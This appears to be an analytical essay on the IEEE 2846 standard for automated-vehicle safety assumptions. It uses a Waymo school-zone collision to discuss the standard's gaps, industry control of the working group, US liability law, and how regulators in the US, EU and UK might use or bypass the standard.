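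The standard's list would help an investigator in this case, although neither the crosswalk scenario nor the intersection scenario quite fits, because the girl crossed in the middle of a block. The limits on speed, acceleration and response time are still the ones an engineer would want. An investigator would know to ask Waymo how fast it assumes a hidden pedestrian may be moving, but the standard gives no figure to compare with the answer.

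Rarity is unlikely to matter much, because a child running into the road outside a school at 8:30 on a Friday is foreseeable under any reading of IEEE's definition. NHTSA also noted other children and a crossing guard nearby.

NHTSA mainly wants to know whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" given the school, the time of day and the young pedestrians. It also plans to examine how Waymo's system is meant to drive in and around school zones, including whether it keeps to speed limits. The limit at the point of impact was 25 mph, so 17 mph was legal, but a 15 mph zone had ended only about 40 feet earlier, which a car covers in 1.6 seconds at 17 mph.

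Two miles an hour may have made the difference. In *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), Waymo says the car slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before it hit the girl. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so the same braking over the same distance would have stopped a car doing

$$\sqrt{17^2 - 6^2} \approx 16\ \text{mph}$$

If the car had been going 15 mph when she appeared at the same distance, it would probably have stopped just short of her. This is a rough estimate based on Waymo's rounded figures, but it shows why approach speed deserves as much attention as braking.

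Waymo defends the car by comparing it with a fully attentive human driver, who, according to its model, would have hit the girl at about 14 mph in the same situation. If both braked at 8 m/s², this means the human would have started braking about a quarter of a second later than the car. Waymo says the reduction in impact speed demonstrates its system's "material safety benefit".

Waymo's post does not name the model, but it is probably the one described in *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022). It represents a sober driver whose eyes are on the danger, with response times fitted to human data. This benchmark is demanding in some respects, because all real drivers look away from the road at times, and the simulated driver gets the result of whichever works best: braking, swerving left or swerving right. In reconstructions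 of fatal crashes, the model prevented 84% of the serious injury risk when responding to somebody else's mistake. Waymo sets the required response time itself and uses a stricter one for pedestrians and cyclists than for vehicles.

The method tests how well a car responds after another road user does something surprising, so it is little help in judging how the car should have approached the line of cars outside the school. If Waymo started its simulated human at 17 mph, as the phrase "in the same situation" suggests, the comparison leaves out the possibility that an attentive driver would have seen the line and slowed to 10 mph. NHTSA could therefore find that the car was going too fast even if Waymo's claim about braking is correct.

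Waymo has been closely involved in the standard. Scott Schnelle, who led the IEEE task force on choosing values, co-wrote the Waymo paper by Kusano and colleagues. The paper cites IEEE 2846 on the problem of having too many combinations of scenarios to test, but Waymo's pass mark comes from the model of a human driver. Its cars must do at least as well as that model within each group of similar scenarios, measured by collisions and serious injuries. They need not beat it in every scenario, a requirement the paper describes as impractical.

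Fault remains undecided. In Waymo's test method, the girl initiated the conflict and the car responded, but those roles describe the order of events, not who was to blame. The NTSB intends to determine a probable cause and recommend improvements, while NHTSA is looking for a safety defect. Neither agency appears to have published a conclusion by early November 2026. At that time, NHTSA was also examining whether Waymo's cars were still passing school buses with their stop signs out (Chen, 2026, *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*).

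NHTSA asked Waymo for much of what an outsider would want to know, including how its cars recognize children and school zones, what paths the car predicted for the people around it, and what measures and values Waymo uses to judge safety. The legible questions do not mention IEEE 2846, and the spaces for the answers are blank in the public copy of Waymo's reply.

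## Whether the standard gives industry's choices official standing

A company that assumes the car ahead will brake at no more than 6 m/s² has decided that its own cars need not allow for harder braking. It can still truthfully say that its model conforms to IEEE 2846, because it has considered maximum braking. A regulator, juror or passenger who hears this may conclude that IEEE considers 6 m/s² safe, even though the company chose the number and IEEE never saw it.

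The list of assumptions could also give industry's choices official standing. Companies that build automated vehicles and their parts had most of the votes on what went into it. If they left something out, a developer could later argue that the accepted standard did not require anyone to consider it. For instance, the list has no entry for whether a child near a crosswalk will step out because she believes she has priority.

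### How its supporters presented it

When the standard came out, Jack Weast called it "a minimum bar and baseline" for governments writing safety rules, according to Fierce Electronics' *New safety standard governs self-driving cars*. He said the working group had already presented it to the UN's vehicle-rules body, to NHTSA and to officials in China. This outreach was reasonable, since IEEE had always intended the standard for governments as well as companies.

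IEEE went further in its January 2022 slides. It argued that a company following other standards, including ISO 26262, ISO 21448 and UL 4600, will build a car to best practice but not necessarily one with acceptable risk, and concluded that "Only IEEE 2846 provides a framework for acceptable risk." Yet the standard's scope disclaims any guarantee of overall safety. The two statements are compatible if a framework can consist of blanks for companies to fill in, but a busy official could easily miss that. The comparison is also unfair to UL 4600, which defines a safe vehicle as one whose overall risk is acceptable and calls for its maker to show evidence that it is.

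Fierce Electronics' article shows how easily coverage can exaggerate the standard's role. Its headline says that the standard "governs" self-driving cars. According to the article, carmakers and governments used to develop their own assumptions but can now work from an agreed approach, and the distance one automated car keeps from another will depend on assumptions in the standard. The article does not mention that each company still supplies the numbers for those assumptions.

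Weast's underlying argument was sound. Some people in the industry had said that only perfect safety was acceptable, and he replied that automated vehicles would then never ship, or would have to drive at 5 mph. He wanted them to drive "in a societally acceptable manner", and expected investigators to ask after a crash whether the car's assumptions about deceleration were right. But they can't determine that from the standard.

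The most direct proposal for official status is in *A Regulatory Framework for Autonomous Vehicle Deployment and Safety* (Vincent, 2021). Kevin Vincent, a former chief counsel of NHTSA, wrote it for SAFE, an American energy-security organization. Intel, which was chairing the group that wrote IEEE 2846, supported the paper. Vincent urged NHTSA to put an industry consensus standard such as IEEE 2846, then still a draft, into the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, which bind every manufacturer. He also wanted the agency to postpone its own research until after adoption and to reject requests to wait for a better standard.

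Vincent argued that the public would not trust safety criteria that companies kept as trade secrets. He also suggested that if an industry standard gave a range of acceptable values, NHTSA could choose a value from it. The standard that IEEE published a year later gives no such ranges.

### Who had a vote

In 2021, by Vincent's count, 30 organizations were taking part alongside Mobileye. They included four carmakers (Fiat Chrysler, Honda, Rivian and Volkswagen), self-driving companies such as Waymo, Aurora and Motional, and a large group of chip and electronics firms. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government research agency, a university in Taiwan and a research institute at the University of Michigan also took part. None of the 30 was an insurer or a group representing pedestrians, cyclists or crash victims, which is a real gap in a standard about what companies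 must expect of people on foot and on bicycles.

Weast stepped down as chair soon after the standard's publication to take a new position at Intel, according to IEEE's *June 2022 Status Report* (2022). The officers since then have come from companies that run or offer automated rides.

| Date | Chair | Other officers |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2020 | Jack Weast, Intel | Qi Hommes, Waymo; Kevin Gay, Uber |
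| June 2022 | Francesca Favaro, Waymo (acting) | Kevin Gay, Uber |
| January 2023 | Kevin Gay, Uber | Francesca Favaro, Waymo; Chris Becker, Zoox |
| May 2026 | Francesca Favaro, Waymo (interim) | Chris Becker, Zoox |

Membership also fell. IEEE's *May 2026 Status Report* (2026) names eight voting companies. All except Zoox were on Vincent's list, though he listed a unit of Uber rather than Uber itself. The established carmakers, the universities and the government research agency no longer vote. Neither do Intel and Mobileye, though either could be among four non-voting companies that the report does not name.

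IEEE does not explain the decline. Some members may have lost interest once the main document was finished. The departure of Intel and Mobileye from the voting list makes it harder to describe the standard as a way to promote RSS. But it does not address the broader worry about industry, because the assumptions would apply to several of the remaining companies' own cars or trucks. Each vote also carries more weight in a group of eight, where it is 12.5% of the total, than in a group of 30, where it is about 3%.

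Defenders of the standard can point out that rival companies wrote it and that Intel could not get its own formula adopted. Competition among these companies helps keep any one of them from imposing its model on the others, but it does little to protect the public from a preference they all share. Every developer benefits from choosing its own parameter values, and the group left them all free to do so. Koopman and colleagues had shown that a braking limit suited to a dry, level road can be badly wrong on an icy hill, so the group also had a good engineering reason to leave the values open, and the published text is consistent with either motive.

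According to IEEE's *Overview of 2023 Projects* (2023), outsiders could attend one meeting as an observer or presenter, after which their organization had to join the IEEE Standards Association to become a member. A cyclists' association could therefore have explained once, for free, how far cyclists drift sideways as they ride. The group also opened its July 2026 workshop to everyone.

Regulators took part mainly as guests. According to Vincent, NHTSA, the agency responsible for vehicle safety, chose not to join, although the group invited it to present its own method for calculating when a collision becomes unavoidable. IEEE says that agencies such as the US Department of Transportation occasionally attend as observers. Because NHTSA didn't join, companies can't claim that it approved the list, but it also had no vote to oppose a weak provision.

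### What a claim of conformance would show

A web search found no company that publicly claims to conform to IEEE 2846, though a company could make the claim in a contract or a confidential filing. The claim would rest largely on the company's own word, because the standard has no procedure for assessing conformity.

A company could support a claim by listing every assumption in the standard that applies to its cars and showing where its model uses each one. That would be useful if the company also disclosed the values.

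A company might include such a claim in a safety case. Aurora, one of the eight voting members, uses a safety case, according to its *Voluntary Safety Self-Assessment* (2022). The overall claim, that Aurora's vehicles are acceptably safe for public roads, rests on smaller claims. A smaller claim in a safety case might be that the car allows for all reasonably foreseeable braking by the vehicle ahead. Conformance to IEEE 2846 would be evidence that the car's model has a limit for that braking. The company would also need traffic data and a defensible threshold for rarity to show that the limit covers all reasonably foreseeable braking.

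Some exaggerated claims about the standard are easy to disprove. It would be false for a company to say that IEEE had approved its 6 m/s² figure, and anyone can read IEEE's disclaimer about overall safety on the working group's home page. The greater risk is a true but uninformative claim, such as "our safety model conforms to IEEE 2846", in a brochure whose readers will not look up what the standard covers.

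Salem and colleagues credit the standard with drawing attention to the need for explicit assumptions, and Li and colleagues call it a step towards including interaction between road users in automated-vehicle standards. Both also criticize what it leaves open, and neither treats conformance as proof that a car is safe.

### What conformance is worth in an American court

Vincent predicted that an industry standard would create a "standard of due care", so a company that ignored it could be liable to anyone injured as a result. Plaintiffs could use the standard's list of assumptions this way. If a company assumed no limit on the response time of the driver behind, its lawyers would have to explain why it left out an assumption the rest of the industry considered necessary.

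Following a standard helps a company's legal defense less than ignoring one hurts it. The leading American case is *The T.J. Hooper*, which a federal appeals court in New York decided in 1932. Two tugs had lost their coal barges in a storm off New Jersey. They had no working radio receivers, so their crews missed the weather warnings. Most tug owners did not supply radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand still found the tugs unseaworthy. He wrote that an industry "never may set its own tests", because courts must in the end decide what care is required.

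In negligence cases, American courts generally treat compliance with a written industry standard as evidence of reasonable care, but not as conclusive evidence. After a crash between two conforming cars, the maker of the rear car could tell a jury that it had considered maximum braking, as the standard requires. The jury would still decide whether a careful company would have assumed a maximum of 6 m/s².

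The company's own records could be used against it in court. If engineers following IEEE 3321 tried 8 m/s², found that the car left long gaps and settled on 6 m/s², the injured person's lawyer would want to show the jury that file. The company could answer that the file proves it weighed the choice carefully. Either way, the argument would be about the number and the reasons for it, as it should be.

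In a strict product-liability case, the jury decides whether the product was defective, not whether its maker was careless, and state courts disagree about whether industry standards are relevant to that question. In *Kim v. Toyota* (2018), a case about a pickup truck sold without electronic stability control as standard equipment, the Supreme Court of California held that a jury may sometimes hear about industry practice when weighing a design's risks and benefits. In *Sullivan v. Werner* (2023), the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania upheld a decision to keep the jury from hearing evidence that a scaffold complied with industry and government standards. Evidence that a vehicle conforms to IEEE 2846 might therefore be admitted in California but excluded in Pennsylvania.

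### If NHTSA adopted the list

A government could give the standard far more weight by writing it into law. Vincent based his proposal on a 1995 statute that tells federal agencies to use voluntary consensus standards. The statute makes an exception where using them would be impractical or conflict with other law, and IEEE 2846 would be hard to adopt as it stands.

NHTSA's *Framework for Automated Driving System Safety* (2020), a request for public comment, explains that a federal vehicle safety standard has to identify some aspect of a vehicle's performance and set a minimum level for it. Courts also require objective tests with repeatable results. IEEE 2846 provides none of this, so NHTSA could use the IEEE list of assumptions to decide what to test but would have to write the tests and thresholds itself.

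NHTSA thought in 2020 that a standard for automated driving might be premature, and warned that measuring the wrong thing could create "an unreliable sense of security". The same might happen if people mistook IEEE's list for a finding that a car drives safely. In the same document, NHTSA asked how it might use ISO 26262, ISO 21448 and UL 4600, which deal mainly with how companies develop and justify their systems.

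Even compliance with a federal standard does not normally protect a manufacturer from a lawsuit, because the federal vehicle safety statute preserves liability under common law. The US Supreme Court made an exception in *Geier v. American Honda* (2000). A driver injured in a 1987 Honda argued that the car should have had an airbag. The court blocked her claim because the federal rule had deliberately let manufacturers choose among several kinds of restraint. The court limited this exception in *Williamson v. Mazda* (2011). It allowed a claim over a seat belt, even though the federal rule let manufacturers choose between two types, because the government had no important regulatory reason for preserving that choice.

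These cases show how an industry's choices could gain full official standing. If NHTSA adopted IEEE's list and declared that it was leaving the values to manufacturers as a matter of policy, a company could argue that federal law protected its choice of 6 m/s² from state lawsuits. The argument might fail, and NHTSA has made no such proposal. The danger arises if a government adopts the list and also endorses leaving the values to manufacturers, whereas a rule that set the values would make them the government's own choices.

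### The stronger effect of European harmonised standards

European Union law gives some standards, called harmonised standards, a legal effect that IEEE 2846 lacks. A recognized European standards organization (CEN, CENELEC or ETSI) adopts them at the European Commission's request. Once the Commission publishes a reference to a harmonised standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities must presume that a product meeting the standard also meets the legal requirements it covers. An authority that disagrees has to show that the product falls short. In the United States, a company's compliance with an industry standard is only evidence for the jury to weigh.

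IEEE is not one of the three recognized organizations, so conformance to IEEE 2846 does not create this presumption. Cars also reach the European market by another route, in which an approval authority checks each type of vehicle against EU and UN regulations, such as the lane-keeping rule with its formula for cut-ins. One of the three organizations could adopt a similar list, but a presumption based on it would be of little use unless somebody also supplied values. Without them, an authority would have to presume that a car was safe in some respect because its maker had stated a value, whatever that value was.

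### Governments' own definitions

So far, governments have mostly written their own definitions of safe driving, as the UN and China did in 2026. A web search found no regulation that cites IEEE 2846, although a permit or procurement contract could refer to it without attracting much notice.

Bloomberg's Stillman reported in *US aims to set guardrails for autonomous vehicle behavior* (2026) that NHTSA had begun planning its own rules for how automated vehicles behave in the United States. Jonathan Morrison, the agency's head, said it would first ask the public and industry to help identify the skills such vehicles need, then develop tests to measure them. He wanted manufacturers to know "with certainty" whether a vehicle met the requirements, and aimed to finish before the end of President Trump's term. The IEEE list can't provide that certainty because it doesn't set values. Members of the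 IEEE group could still propose their scenarios as a starting point for the tests, which would give the list some influence without making it law.

Britain is taking a less numerical approach. Its Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires a statement of safety principles, and the government's draft sets the standard at that of a careful and competent human driver. The draft builds ten principles from observable driving behaviour, according to *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government*, by the trade association techUK. techUK welcomed the decision to avoid numerical targets and asked the government to apply the principles flexibly. If Parliament approves the statement, British companies may have as much freedom to choose their braking assumptions as IEEE gives them, but elected politicians will have granted it after a public consultation.

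IEEE's list could also reach regulators through other standards. IEEE's *February 2024 Status Report* (2024) describes efforts to arrange formal links with committees at SAE and ISO, and by May 2026 the IEEE group's contacts included an ISO working group on scenarios for developing automated driving. If those committees reuse the list, a regulator that adopts their standards may adopt some of the list's assumptions without citing IEEE 2846.

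### Koopman's broader view of safety

Philip Koopman helped redraft the project's scope in 2020, and his company, Edge Case Research, was on Vincent's list of members. In later work, he argues that a car can drive according to a sound model and still be unsafe, an objection that better values would not resolve.

In *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman and Widen (2024) argue that carmakers' usual definition of safety, the absence of unreasonable risk, is too narrow for a car without a driver. Engineers following that definition typically list the hazards, reduce the risk from each and call the car safe when no single risk is unreasonable. A driverless car also has to recognize when conditions exceed what its designers planned for, obey the law and avoid creating problems for everyone else on the street.

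In *Quick Look At Redefining Safety*, Koopman (2025) said the absence of unreasonable risk means "not dangerous enough to be recalled", and compared it to food that is merely not poisonous. In earlier slides, Koopman (2024) proposed that a car be acceptable only if a safety case shows that it meets every safety constraint in a comprehensive set. Under that definition, keeping a generous gap on the motorway could not make up for blocking a fire engine.

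Koopman and Widen review ISO 26262, ISO 21448 and UL 4600 in their discussion of existing definitions, but not IEEE 2846. Their examples of real incidents are still useful for testing how much of the problem IEEE's list covers.

| Incident | Would the list have addressed it? |
|---|---|
| A robotaxi hit a pedestrian whom another car had thrown into its path, stopped, then pulled over with the person underneath | Not the dragging, because the list covers how people move and not what the car should do after a crash |
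| A robotaxi entered a junction on green and hit a fire truck crossing on red with its siren on | Partly, because the intersection scenarios include vehicles that go against a signal, but not the duty to yield to a siren |
| A robotaxi tracked the front half of an articulated bus and ran into the back half | No, because the standard excludes perception errors |
| Robotaxis got in the way of San Francisco's emergency services, with 74 incidents reported by the fire department | No, because a car can block a street without misjudging anyone's speed or braking |
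| A manufacturer programmed its system to roll through stop signs at up to 5.6 mph | No, because the standard does not prescribe the ego vehicle's behaviour |

The incidents in the fire department's reports may also have been unfairly distributed across the city. Koopman and Widen note that 11 of the 74 happened in or around the Tenderloin, a small, poor district. A company could reduce the total number of crashes in a city while imposing much of the remaining trouble on one neighbourhood, and limits on speed or braking would not reveal this.

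Other standards deal with perception errors and the overall safety case, which fits poorly with the claim in IEEE's slides that IEEE 2846 offers the only framework for acceptable risk. The alternatives have a similar weakness. Koopman and Widen point out that under UL 4600, the company that writes the safety case also decides what "safe" means.

Recent events support the broader view. According to Stillman, Waymo recalled thousands of vehicles and suspended its freeway service after its cars drove through construction zones at speed. A car could do that even if its designers had chosen a cautious value for every assumption in IEEE 2846, because those assumptions are about other road users, not cones and barriers.
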